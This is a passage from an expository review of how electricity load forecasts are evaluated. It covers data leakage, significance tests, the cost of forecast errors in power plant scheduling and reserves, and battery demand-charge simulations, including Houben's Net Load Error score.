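| New England | TimesNet | 4.02 | 1.91 | 2.19 |
| Unnamed US or Canadian utility | Chronos-2 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 2.58 |
| Unnamed US or Canadian utility | TimesNet | 3.14 | 2.24 | 2.47 |
| California | Chronos-2 | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.60 |
| California | TimesNet | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.50 |

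Chronos-2 won on all three grids with exact inputs and lost on all three with noisy ones. In California, it did slightly worse with noisy inputs than with no inputs. With half as much noise it still led on all three grids, so the result depends on how large the errors in real input forecasts are. The artificial noise also varies independently from hour to hour, whereas a real temperature forecast that is too low at 3 pm is usually too low at 4 pm as well.

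Errors in weather forecasts affect demand forecasts less at the low-voltage level of the network. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) reports that adding temperature to models of low-voltage feeders barely changed the models' accuracy, whether the temperatures were actual or forecast.

### Information from after the deadline

Leakage occurs when a model uses information it could not have had when the forecast was due. Using observed weather is one example, and splitting data randomly into training and test sets is another. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) treats the scores from a random split as a best case that real forecasts will not match.

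Even careful researchers can introduce leakage. Weather agencies label each run of a weather model with its starting time, but the results come out hours later. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, compared the publication times of 128,656 forecast runs, sold by a commercial vendor, with the deadlines of two British electricity auctions. The day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 local time. A researcher rebuilding a past forecast would naturally use the latest run that started before the deadline. For the main US global weather model, that run was not yet out on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The difference arises because the clock change moves the deadline an hour earlier relative to the model's schedule, so a researcher who checked the method only in winter would have found almost no leakage.

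The vendor also turns these runs into demand forecasts. At the day-ahead deadline, the wrongly chosen forecasts looked 13–18% more accurate than those that were complete in time. Little of this difference comes from their being more recent. The vendor's early-morning runs are its most accurate for demand and its midnight runs its least accurate, for reasons Alfalah could not establish. At the afternoon auction in summer, one of the wrongly chosen forecasts was 8.6% less accurate than the right one. Leakage therefore doesn't always make a model look better, and a standard discount can't correct for it.

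Past loads used as inputs can also leak information from the forecast period. Castillo, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework for Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Machine Learning*, forecast the load of Ecuadorian substations over windows of one week and 30 days, using loads from 4 to 24 hours earlier as inputs. When a 30-day forecast is due, the load four hours before the window's last hour is almost 30 days in the future. They describe no step that replaces such loads with forecasts of them, and the R² of XGBoost, the best model, fell only from 0.993 for the week to 0.983 for the month. Such a small drop would be expected if the models used measured loads throughout, in which case the study compares forecasts made a few hours ahead.

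Some pretrained models have also been tested on data they were trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes several cases, including an energy study in which every pretrained model had been pretrained on the test set. In another benchmark, with three such test sets, it reports that the exposed models had an advantage of 47% to 184% in squared error. Since an error can't fall by more than 100%, these figures presumably show how much higher the best unexposed rivals' errors were. Designs that guard against this problem have drawbacks too, according to *fev-bench* (2025). If organisers withhold the test data, researchers can't see which series their model gets wrong, and if forecasters submit their forecasts in advance, they must wait months for the results.

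### One short test

A model can also rank first because the test period happened to suit it. Xing and Kaheh tested only on July to December, so poor spring forecasts would not have lowered a model's score. The usual remedy is a rolling test, in which the researcher trains on all the data up to some date, forecasts the next stretch, then moves the date forward and repeats, so that the final score covers many starting points.

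Castillo and colleagues used this rolling design for their one-week windows, moving forward 24 hours at a time. They also left a 24-hour gap between training and test data so that the last training hours would not overlap with the first test hours. But one of their networks produced forecasts for only part of the period, so the one-week comparison of all four models covers 240 hours. A rolling design helps only if every model completes it, and it should cover at least a full year.

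### Could the gap be luck?

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard check in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each period t, the analyst takes the difference between the two models' losses:

d(t) = loss of model A − loss of model B

The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error, pinball loss or almost anything else. If the models are equally good, d averages zero in the long run. The test divides the observed average by its standard error:

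DM = average of d / √(V/n)

Here n is the number of periods and V is the long-run variance of d,

V = γ₀ + 2 × (w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance, γₖ is the covariance between values of d that are k periods apart, and the weights w shrink as k grows. If the models are equally good, DM falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The covariances matter because errors persist. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) shows that errors in the German grid operators' day-ahead forecasts are strongly correlated from one hour to the next, so a year of 8,760 hourly errors holds much less evidence than 8,760 independent trials. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices in Europe* (2017) keeps the hourly values and allows for correlation up to 23 hours apart. But forecasters make all 24 forecasts for a day at the same time from the same information, and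 Maciejowska and colleagues point out that the hourly differences in loss may then break the test's assumption that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends adding up each day's losses and testing the daily totals.

Suppose that over 365 days model A has a MAPE of 3.0% and model B 2.9%. The daily difference averages 0.10 points and has a standard deviation of 0.9. If the days were unrelated, the standard error would be 0.9/√365 = 0.047 and DM would be 2.1, which is significant. Now let the differences have a correlation of 0.4 one day apart, 0.2 two days apart, 0.1 three days apart and zero after that. With the weights that *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses, which reach back seven days to cover the weekly cycle, the calculation is

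V = 0.81 × [1 + 2 × (7/8 × 0.4 + 6/8 × 0.2 + 5/8 × 0.1)] = 1.72

DM = 0.10 / √(1.72/365) = 0.10 / 0.069 = 1.46

This gap is not significant, because two equally good models would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time. If the true gap is 0.10 points, a test would need about 660 days for a gap of that size to be significant, and the worse model would come out ahead in about a third of 30-day tests.

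A non-significant result doesn't show that the two models are equally good. In the example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.03 to 0.23 points, so B might be clearly better. Only a narrow interval around zero would support calling them equal. Suyono and colleagues overlooked this when they compared seven models of weekly transformer load in Java over 52 weeks. They found no significant difference using a Friedman test, which compares the models' rankings week by week, and took this as strong support for simple models. Six of the seven were trend curves that used only the date, so the study provides little evidence about complex models in any case.

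A statistically significant difference between models can be misleading. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would be expected to produce about two significant differences. The test also does not correct for a competing model that was left untuned, or for weather data that would not have been available when the forecast was made. If such a flaw affects every day, a longer test period makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

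## Simulations that put a price on errors in power plant scheduling

A significance test can show that one forecaster makes smaller errors than another, but not what the difference is worth. To put a price on it, researchers simulate the operator's job. They schedule power plants from the forecast, run the grid on the load that actually occurred, and compare the cost with that of a schedule made with perfect foresight. The difference is the regret:

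regret = cost of serving actual load with the forecast's schedule − cost of serving it with the best schedule

### How the simulations work

Most operators schedule from a single forecast and rely on reserves, sized by simple rules, to cover its errors, as Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Application-Driven Learning*, observe. Simulations usually copy this. They begin with the unit commitment problem, which in simple form is to find the schedule that minimises

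Σ [c × p(t) + S × y(t)] + V × Σ z(t)

Here p(t) is a plant's output in hour t, c is its cost per megawatt-hour and S its start-up cost, and y(t) is 1 if the plant starts in that hour and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum covers every plant and every hour. The unserved load is z(t), and V is the price the researchers put on it. The schedule must satisfy these conditions:

total output in hour t + z(t) = forecast load in hour t
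m × u(t) ≤ p(t) ≤ M × u(t)
y(t) ≥ u(t) − u(t − 1)

The variable u(t) is 1 when a plant is on and 0 when it is off, so the constraints keep a running plant's output between its minimum m and maximum M and an idle plant's output at zero. They also make y(t) equal 1 whenever a plant goes from off to on. Full versions add minimum running times, limits on how fast output can change, and power line capacity. The researchers then solve the problem again with actual load in place of the forecast, keeping the slow plants on or off as first scheduled.

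V is the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they want and don't get. Studies usually set it at thousands of dollars, far above the cost of producing electricity. In Ma's three-plant example, the operator starts plant X alone if the forecast is 100 MW. If load turns out to be 101 MW and nothing else can start in time, 1 MWh goes unserved, and with V at $10,000 the hour costs $13,000. With perfect foresight the hour would have cost $4,030, so the regret is $8,970. If instead the forecast is 101 MW and load is 100 MW, the operator runs plant Y for $4,000 when X would have cost $3,000, a regret of $1,000. Forecasting 1 MW too low therefore costs about nine times as much as forecasting 1 MW too high.

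### Early estimates of what accuracy is worth

Studies in the 1990s found that better forecasts saved money, but not a great deal. Ranaweera, Karady and Farmer (1997), in *Economic impact analysis of load forecasting*, ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs, for forecasts of different accuracy. They concluded that an error of 5% was economically acceptable because reducing it further brought no noticeable saving, according to *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and Hug, 2021).

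Hobbs, Jitprapaikulsarn and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts*, did find savings when MAPE was below 5%. They simulated errors with the same distribution and correlations as those that users of a neural-network forecaster had experienced, then ran unit commitment and dispatch for several different sets of plants and loads. When MAPE was between 3% and 5%, cutting it by one percentage point lowered variable generation costs by about 0.1% to 0.3%. They conservatively estimated that a 10,000 MW utility could save up to $1.6 million a year. If that utility supplied 6,000 MW on average at a variable cost of $20 per megawatt-hour, it would spend about $1.05 billion a year, so the saving would be about 0.15%. A saving that small is easy to miss in a simulation with random errors, which may be why the two studies appear to disagree.

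Hobbs and colleagues priced a low forecast as a purchase of expensive power from peaking plants or the spot market, which assumes there is power to buy. Ortega-Vazquez and Kirschen (2006), in *Economic impact assessment of load forecast errors considering the cost of interruptions*, dropped this assumption. They split the daily cost into start-ups, dispatch and the expected cost of energy not served when generating units break down. A high forecast leads to unnecessary start-ups and more reserve than the grid needs. A low one uses up reserve, and the cost shows only if a plant then fails, so a study that leaves out breakdowns will underestimate the cost of low forecasts.

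### Estimates for grids with wind, solar and storage

The slow plants on a modern grid have to supply net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, so forecasting too much wind leaves the operator as short of power as forecasting too little demand. Many recent simulations therefore vary the wind or solar forecast, and their results also apply to load errors of the same size and timing. Their estimates of the value of accuracy differ greatly.

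*Getting brighter* (2026) simulates the south-eastern United States with solar at 45% of installed capacity and 43 GW of storage, equal to a third of peak demand. In this simulation, better day-ahead solar forecasts save $87 million a year, or $0.13 per megawatt-hour of load. That is within or below the range of earlier estimates for grids with much less solar, because storage and planned curtailment (turning solar farms down) absorb many of the errors. A report published by the California Energy Commission found that making day-ahead solar forecasts 20% more accurate cut fuel and start-up costs by 0.06% to 3%, depending on the test grid. Wright, Landwehr and Chartan modelled the South African and a US power system and found that the value of better wind and solar forecasts levels off as the forecasts improve, much as Ranaweera and colleagues had found for load forecasts.

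Studies of small test grids report much larger figures. *Environment-Dependent Components Identification of Behind-the-Meter Resources via Inverse Optimization* (2025) estimates how much solar power, storage and temperature-controlled equipment customers own, and uses the estimates to forecast load. Compared with a standard machine learning method, its forecasts cut the cost of real-time adjustments by 58.4% and the total cost by 17.6%, mainly because fewer plants had to start or stop at short notice. Both methods had only six days of training data, so the standard method may have been a weak comparison.

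Zhang and colleagues used loads from the 2012 Global Energy Forecasting Competition to simulate a grid with six generators and three batteries. With forecasts from an ordinary regression, whose MAPE was 5.8%, the average cost was 24% higher than with perfect foresight. A neural network with a MAPE of 5.4% reduced the excess to 22%. The saving per point of MAPE was more than ten times what Hobbs and colleagues reported. The most likely explanation is that the small grid has little room to adjust when the forecast is wrong.

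### A shortfall of 300 MW

Suppose load exceeds the forecast by 300 MW in one evening hour. If the operator has fast gas turbines to spare, and they cost $80 more per megawatt-hour than the plants that a better forecast would have started, the error costs

300 MW × 1 hour × $80 = $24,000

If there are no turbines left and no reserve either, the operator has to cut off customers. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour the same error costs

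300 MW × 1 hour × $10,000 = $3 million

Now suppose load is 300 MW below the forecast, and one 300 MW plant is running unnecessarily. Its minimum output is 120 MW, and its power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than the power it displaces, which adds $2,400 an hour. Starting the plant cost $20,000 and it must run for at least eight hours, so the error costs $39,200 in total.

Starting a plant that turns out not to be needed therefore costs more than covering one hour of shortfall with spare turbines, but less than covering two. It costs $39,200, while cutting off 300 MW of customers for an hour costs $3 million. An operator with no turbines left would save money on average by starting the plant if the chance of such a cut were above 1.3%, the ratio of the two costs.

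The same forecast can therefore do almost no harm on one day and a lot of harm on another. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) tests this on a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels and storage. When the microgrid could draw up to 40 kW from the main grid, imports made up for most of the forecast errors, and the forecasts trained on squared error sometimes gave the lowest daily cost. When the connection was limited to 18 kW, the microgrid could no longer make up for low forecasts by importing more, and the rankings by accuracy and by cost differed more.

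The time of day matters for the same reason. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, errors were cheap between hours 7 and 12, when load was fairly steady and the batteries still held plenty of energy. They were expensive between hours 15 and 19, when load was rising and the spare capacity ran out. Part of the difference arose because the forecasts were also less accurate in the later hours.

### Two forecasts with the same average error

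An example grid has a load of 20,000 MW in each of five evening hours, 300 MW plants of the kind described above, and 500 MW of reserve kept for breakdowns. One forecast is too high or too low by 300 MW at random: 20,300, 19,700, 19,700, 20,300 and 20,300 MW. The other is 19,700 MW in every hour. Both have an MAE and an RMSE of 300 MW and a MAPE of 1.5%.

With the mixed forecast, the operator schedules enough slow plants for 20,300 MW. Those plants can't stop and start between hours, so they also cover the two hours when the forecast was too low, and the grid has one plant too many all evening. With the low forecast, the operator schedules plants for 19,700 MW and is one plant short all evening. The turbines supply the missing 300 MW for five hours, which costs $120,000, or $100,000 after subtracting the start-up cost of the unused plant.

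If there are no spare turbines, the operator has to use the reserve, which falls from 500 to 200 MW. Nobody loses power unless something breaks, and the evening looks $20,000 cheaper than with perfect foresight. But if there is a 5% chance that a 500 MW plant fails and takes an hour to replace, the expected cost of the resulting 300 MW power cut is $150,000.

| | Errors in both directions | Always 300 MW too low |
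|---|---|---|
| MAE (MW) | 300 | 300 |
| Mean error (MW) | −60 | +300 |
| Slow plants running | One too many | One too few |
| Extra cost, turbines to spare | $39,200 | $100,000 |
| Expected extra cost, only the reserve left | $39,200 | $130,000 |
| Extra cost, nothing left | $39,200 | About $15 million |

A forecast that was always 300 MW too high would lead to the same schedule and cost as the mixed one. The mixed forecast does well here partly because the load is flat. If the evening had a sharp one-hour peak, a forecast whose errors had random signs would be too low at the peak about half the time, though a one-hour shortfall costs only $24,000 when spare turbines are available.

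A constant bias is the easiest kind of error to fix. If forecasts are always 300 MW too low, the operator can add 300 MW to each one. Bias does the most damage when it appears only under some conditions, such as the hottest evenings, and disappears in the yearly average.

Errors that keep the same sign also drain the grid's stored energy. One example comes from hydropower, where the uncertain quantity is the water flowing into reservoirs. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) simulates Brazil's grid over 2,000 possible five-year periods. Persistently optimistic forecasts led operators to use up water and delay running other plants, until the reservoirs were so low that they needed the most expensive plants and sometimes had to cut supply. The average cost was about seven times that of the policy without the optimism. Batteries refill within a day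 or so, unlike reservoirs, so the effect of these errors would build up less on a grid that relies on batteries.

### Commitment: hard to undo

The cost of a bias depends on which decision it affects. When operators decide which slow plants to start, a forecast that is too low usually costs more than one that is too high, and the gap is largest when fast plants are scarce. Spyrou, Hytowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Imbalance Risk with Reserves and Flexibility Options*, modelled a grid resembling that of Texas, with 26 GW of wind. It had 61 GW of plants that must receive their instructions a day ahead and only 8 GW that could start within an hour. The day-ahead forecast of net load had almost no bias, but its largest errors were about a fifth of net load. At a net load of 40 GW, such an error would be 8 GW, as much as all the fast plants could supply. The operator could also raise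 output from plants already running, if they had spare capacity.

The cost of a commitment error rises in jumps, as it did in Ma's three-plant example. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2025), in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment*, show how irregular this can be. They combined two wind forecasts in different proportions on a 24-node test grid with six 400 MW wind farms, treating load as known. They priced lost load at $25,000 per megawatt-hour and curtailed wind at $50. These are some of the results:

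| Weight on one of the forecasts | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| 45.3% | $1,816,795 |
| 48.3% | $1,840,149 |
| 50.0% | $1,814,656 |
| 50.2% | $1,806,985 |

The 48.3% mixture comes from a standard formula that gives more weight to the forecast with the lower RMSE. It had a lower RMSE than the 50.2% mixture (0.379 against 0.382) but cost $33,164 a day more. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) likewise finds that a solar forecast with a higher MAPE can lead to a lower operating cost.

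The dollar figure needs some caution because, at $25,000 per megawatt-hour of lost load, $33,164 corresponds to only 1.3 MWh, so a few hours of slight shortage could decide the ranking. The simulated operator could also adjust only plants that were already running, which makes shortages more frequent than on a grid with turbines that can start quickly.

Operators can correct a commitment error for slow plants in time only by using other, faster resources. *Getting brighter* finds that flexible gas plants are a substitute for a better solar forecast, because the day-ahead forecast matters less if the operator can decide later in the day which gas plants to run.

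A forecast that is too high also costs more when wind and solar output is large. The unneeded plants can't go below their minimum output, so the operator may have to turn down wind or solar farms. At Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth's prices, turning them down by 300 MW costs $15,000 an hour, far less than the $7.5 million for a power cut of the same size.

### Reserves: cheap to hold, expensive to lack

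Operators hold upward reserve to cover shortfalls and downward reserve to cover surpluses when net load deviates, as *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) sets out. An operator that holds too much reserve pays for capacity it doesn't use, and that payment rises roughly in line with the amount. In the Texas-like simulation, reserves for forecast errors cost $52 million a year on a grid with total costs of $8.6 billion. The cost of too little upward reserve is the value of lost load multiplied by the chance of needing the missing reserve, and that chance rises at an increasing rate as the margin shrinks. The cheapest amount is therefore a high quantile of net load, as in the quantile rule. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) confirms this for grids with much wind and solar.

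Reserve size depends more on the worst errors than on the average error. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) sizes the reserve as the extra capacity that would have covered 99.5% of past shortfalls. Two forecasts with equal MAE can therefore need very different reserves. In *Getting brighter*, better solar forecasts cut the reserves for forecast errors by 30%, mostly by removing large, infrequent errors.

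Reserve planned for small forecast errors can protect poorly against larger ones. *Flexible Ramping Product Procurement in Day-Ahead Markets* (2024) plans for forecast errors with a standard deviation of 3% of net load, then exposes the schedule to errors with a standard deviation of up to 12%. Under one of the reserve rules it tests, costs rise steeply as the errors grow.

A reserve set as a flat percentage of forecast load can fall short even when it is large. *Cost Attribution And Risk-Averse Unit Commitment In Power Grids Using Integrated Gradient* (2024) compares reserves of 10%, 20% and 30% over a simulated year, and in one comparison between 4,000 and 34,000 MWh of demand went unserved. At $10,000 per MWh, that would cost $40 million to $340 million. One of the shortfalls came mainly from a wind forecast that was about 2,000 MWh too high at 9 pm. The study's own method, which accounts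 for such risks when choosing plants, left less than 1,000 MWh unserved with a general reserve of only 5%. This suggests that where and when the reserve is available matters at least as much as its total size.

Scheduling more power than the median forecast does not always save money, however. Spyrou and colleagues compared ordinary reserves with a new product, flexibility options, which factors the likely cost of real-time corrections into the day-ahead schedule. With the options, the schedule was above the median forecast in 36% of hours, compared with 1% with ordinary reserves. Day-ahead costs rose by $80 million a year, while real-time costs and shortage penalties fell by $59 million. The net difference was smaller than the scheduling software's tolerance, so scheduling above the median more often brought no clear saving on a grid that already held reserves for most errors.

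Operators can partly correct a reserve shortage by ordering more fast plants to start during the day as newer forecasts arrive, but if a plant fails first, it is too late to buy the missing reserve.

### Dispatch: quick to correct

Small dispatch errors cost little in either direction because the operator resets the output of running plants every few minutes. Spyrou and colleagues plotted the change in production cost between the day-ahead schedule and real time against the error in net load. Separate straight lines for errors in each direction explained 82% to 87% of the variation, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to the error over the simulated range. Shortfalls usually cost more per megawatt because each additional plant costs more to run than the last.

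Whether it costs more to forecast too high or too low depends on the grid, though. *Improving Sequential Market Coordination via Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2024) simulates grids with different costs for changing output at short notice. Forecasting less wind than expected cut operating costs by 8% where raising output was expensive, while forecasting more wind cut costs where lowering output was expensive. An operator with many inflexible plants and a lot of midday solar could therefore lose more from a load forecast that is too high than from one that is too low.

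Dispatch also needs forecasts over a much shorter horizon. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) estimates the value of a perfect forecast when New England's thermal plants have to make up for changes in offshore wind. Knowing net demand one hour ahead cut the annual cost by 8.07%, while knowing it six hours ahead cut it by only 2.28%. The model has no start-up costs or minimum running times, so these savings come mostly from dispatch. Adding slow plants could make the longer forecast more valuable.

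Even here, errors that keep the same sign can do harm. Some operators use look-ahead dispatch, which chooses current output with the next hour or so in view. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026) compares it with a method that needs only current net load and a 10-minute forecast. It measures cost as the profit that plants give up by following the operator's instructions. Look-ahead dispatch did better with accurate forecasts but worse once errors reached between 1% and 3%. It did worse because the simulated errors persisted from one interval to the next and affected the whole planned path. The test grid was a single node with one simple model of the errors, so the crossover point may differ on other grids.

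## Simulations of battery scheduling and peak reduction

Many factories, offices and campuses pay both a price for each kilowatt-hour and a demand charge, a fee on the highest power they drew from the grid during the month. Network companies levy it because they have to build lines big enough for the peak. Customers with a battery can reduce this fee by storing energy when load is low and using it at the peak, provided they know roughly when the peak will come and how large it will be. *Peak Forecasting for Battery-based Energy Optimizations in Campus Microgrids* (2020) describes a neural network that predicts the highest and lowest hours of each day, and estimates that a 4 MWh battery run on those predictions would save a campus $496,320 a year.

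Errors in scheduling power plants cost money on the day they happen, but under a demand charge, an error in a single hour can raise the bill for the whole month.

### One evening and the bill for a month

Take an invented factory that pays $15 a month for each kilowatt of its highest draw and owns a battery that stores 100 kWh and delivers up to 100 kW. On the busiest evening of the month its load is 500 kW at 4 pm, 560 at 5 pm, 600 at 6 pm, 560 at 7 pm and 500 at 8 pm. Without the battery, the charge would be 600 × $15 = $9,000. The best the battery can do is hold the draw at the level L at which it just runs empty:

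(560 − L) + (600 − L) + (560 − L) = 100

This gives 540 kW, a charge of $8,100 and a saving of $900.

Suppose the forecast has the right shape but puts the peak at 5 pm. The battery's schedule is then 20 kWh at 4 pm, 60 at 5 pm and 20 at 6 pm. At 6 pm the factory needs 600 kW, the battery supplies 20, and the grid supplies 580. The charge is $8,700, even if the battery holds the draw to 540 kW on every other day of the month. That one hour loses two thirds of the saving, and the battery cannot recover it later in the month.

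The damage depends on how the battery works as well as on the forecast. The battery above follows its plan whatever the load turns out to be. Another kind reads the meter and discharges whenever the draw would exceed a target, which it takes from the forecast. The table shows the highest draw with each:

| Forecast for the evening | MAE (kW) | Battery follows the plan (kW) | Battery follows the meter (kW) |
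|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 540 | 540 |
| Peak one hour early | 40 | 580 | 540 |
| No peak, 500 kW throughout | 44 | 580 | 600 |
| 60 kW too low in every hour | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The forecast with the largest average error gives a perfect result with the first battery, because the plan depends only on the shape of evening demand, which the forecast got right. With the second battery, the same forecast sets the target too low, at 480 kW, so the battery is empty by 6 pm. A forecast that puts the peak at the wrong hour spoils the first battery's plan but leaves the second battery's target correct.

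### Net Load Error

Houben (2025), in *An Economic Evaluation of Supervised Learning for Short-term Forecasting and Control*, a doctoral thesis, turned a simulation of this kind into a score for forecasts. Houben, Ajanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Net Load Error*, had earlier proposed the score partly as an answer to the double penalty. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the load so that it runs from 0 to 1, and add a battery with no losses that can store 1 unit for an hour and charge or discharge at up to 1 unit.
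2. Each hour, take the forecast for the next H hours and find the charging plan that minimises

   highest planned draw + 100 × (final charge − current charge)²

   The squared term stops the plan from simply emptying the battery by the end of the horizon.
3. Carry out only the first hour of the plan. The draw in that hour is the actual load plus whatever the battery takes in, or minus what it gives out.
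4. Update the battery's charge and repeat for the next hour, to the end of the test period.
5. Add up each day's highest draw and multiply by the demand charge.
6. Repeat the whole run with actual loads in place of the forecast, and subtract:

Net Load Error = charges with the forecast − charges with the actual loads

This score is a regret, so the best value to expect is zero. The charge applies to each day's peak rather than the month's, so one bad evening raises the charge for only that day, whereas for the factory it raised the charge for the whole month. The battery also follows its plan for a full hour, even if the load differs greatly from the forecast.

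Adding the same amount to every hour of a forecast raises the planned peak equally under every possible plan, so the best plan doesn't change. A forecast that was 300 MW too low in every hour would therefore have a Net Load Error of zero, even though it would leave a grid operator one power plant short all evening. The score measures whether a forecast gets the shape of the day's demand right, but doesn't measure errors in its overall level.

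### Trees, networks and two different rankings

Houben tested six learned models and a linear regression on 12 load series, three at each of four levels. He calls the largest level, with loads of 1 to 50 GW, "county", though it includes New York State as well as Los Angeles. The "town" series are Portuguese, with loads of 5 to 50 MW. The neighbourhood series are mostly groups of American commercial buildings, and the smallest are single buildings drawing up to 2 kW. The tree-based models were a random forest and the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM. The neural networks were a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), N-BEATS (which forecasts by adding up component curves) and a Temporal Fusion Transformer.

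Each model was trained on one year of hourly data, then forecast load 1, 4, 8, 24 and 48 hours ahead in separate summer and winter test periods from another year. The inputs were the load in up to 72 previous hours, calendar information and the measured (not forecast) temperature. Houben, Heleno and colleagues (2026) have since published the study as a journal article, *Short-term electricity load forecasting*.

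On the usual measures, the tree-based models were slightly better on average at most levels. The neural networks were competitive on MAE and RMSE for county load, and on MAPE for single buildings, where MAPE is unreliable. The linear regression was competitive only for county load 1 to 4 hours ahead, where it beat some of the more complicated models.

The ranking changed under Net Load Error. From 8 hours ahead, the networks scored better than the trees and the regression on county load, and often on town load too. Houben's plots suggest a reason. The trees followed the daily pattern closely but sometimes underestimated extreme peaks, while the networks predicted higher peaks but had rougher forecasts and overestimated load in quiet hours. Overestimating load at 3 am adds to the MAE but has little effect on a battery held for the evening.

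The scores disagree most clearly at town level and at shorter horizons, though this evidence comes from three series per level. For county load, the networks had already caught up with the trees on RMSE at about 24 hours ahead, so a battery owner using RMSE would not have made a much worse choice. Houben's *Marshall Plan Scholarship Final Report* (2023) used an earlier version of the score, with a monthly demand charge and prices that varied over time. Its preliminary results pointed the same way, which is some evidence that the daily charge alone doesn't explain the networks' lead.

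Net Load Error also fell as the horizon lengthened, whereas ordinary errors grew. Houben puts the fall down to the controller having more time to plan. That can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison run with actual loads also plans over the longer horizon. The falling score does show that errors far ahead did less harm to the plan, which makes sense when the program revises it every hour.

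I would expect a battery that follows its meter to produce yet another ranking.

Errors in timing and in level had opposite effects on the factory's two batteries. Net Load Error applies only to the battery that follows a plan. Other researchers are building scores for other uses, such as the one in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which links peak forecasts for street-level cables to the risk of overloading them.

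### Forecasts that ran low in summer

Relative to the regression, most models did worse in summer than in winter at every level except single buildings. XGBoost forecast the winter peaks in Los Angeles well but underestimated the peaks around 31 August 2017 at every horizon from 1 to 48 hours.

Houben measured the skewness of the forecast errors, which is positive when the errors have a long tail of forecasts that were much too low. For county load, the networks' skewness was 0.83 in summer and −0.06 in winter, and the trees' was 0.12 and 0.04. For neighbourhoods in summer, it was 1.48 for the networks and 0.56 for the trees. The networks had the better Net Load Error on county load despite a longer tail of large under-forecasts in summer. An unbiased forecast can still have skewed errors if it misses badly on a few hot days, and those are the days that set a demand charge.

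Houben, Ajanovic and colleagues (2024), in *What is a good load forecast?*, trace the problem to the distribution of the load. Winter loads are spread fairly evenly around their average, while summer loads have a long upper tail, and the researchers had applied the same mathematical transformation to the whole year. They suggest a separate model or transformation for each season. The short training record probably contributed too, because a model trained on one summer has little basis for predicting loads in a hotter one.

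### What a demand charge did to a village's savings

Houben, Cosic and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal dispatch of a multi-energy system microgrid under uncertainty*, simulated a small energy community in Carinthia, Austria. Its nine members share solar panels, a 14 kWh battery and a hot-water store with an electric heater. A controller planned 48 hours ahead from XGBoost forecasts of load and solar output and revised the plan every five minutes through May 2021. The table, from Houben's thesis, gives the saving compared with a simple rule that stores surplus solar power:

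| Tariff | Saving with real forecasts (%) | Saving with perfect foresight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price varies by time of day | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Flat price and demand charge | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| Time-of-day price and demand charge | 3.3 | 24.7 |

Forecast errors cost the community about a seventh of the possible saving with time-of-day prices alone, and nearly all of it with a demand charge. Time-of-day prices are known in advance, and a wrong forecast at noon on one day loses only a few cents. The demand charge depends on the highest of the month's almost 9,000 five-minute readings. In the simulation, the draw in each step equals the planned draw plus the forecast error, so one large error at a busy moment can wipe out the peak reduction planned for the whole month. A battery that adjusted to the meter within those five minutes would cancel part of the error, so the simulation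 probably overstates the loss.

Under time-of-day prices, savings rose steadily with battery size, from 6.3% at 14 kWh to 15.6% at 84 kWh, but the gap between these savings and those with perfect foresight also widened, from 1.1 to 5.2 percentage points. With a flat price and a demand charge, savings from real forecasts were 0.0% at 14 kWh, 7.1% at 28 kWh, 3.3% at 42 kWh and 10.6% at 84 kWh. A bigger battery shouldn't save less, but such jumps would be expected when the result depends on a few minutes of a single month.

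The euro figures may also be unreliable. The demand charge of €5,071 makes up 87% of the bill under the simple rule. At €16.78 per kilowatt, it implies a peak of 302 kW, but the community's energy bill of €734 pays for an average draw of only 3 or 4 kW. The charge would fit a peak of about 25 kW billed for twelve months. If the charge was calculated that way, perfect foresight would have saved roughly 10% of a true monthly bill, not 24.7%. The main finding still holds, because with real forecasts and a flat price the controller hardly lowered the peak.

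The ranking by Net Load Error is therefore of little use to a customer without a demand charge. The tariff changed the value of a better forecast far more than the choice between trees and neural networks is likely to.

### The predict-and-optimise competition

The 2021 IEEE competition on a university campus near Melbourne tested forecasting and scheduling together. Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy*, describe the task. Teams forecast the load of six buildings and the output of six solar installations for every quarter of an hour in November 2020, then scheduled classes and batteries for the month. The organisers gave them the actual weather and electricity prices. Leaving aside some optional activities, the cost to minimise was

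cost of energy at market prices + 0.005 × (highest draw in kW)²

A peak of 1,000 kW costs $5,000 and a peak of 1,100 kW costs $6,050, so a 10% higher peak raises the charge by 21%.

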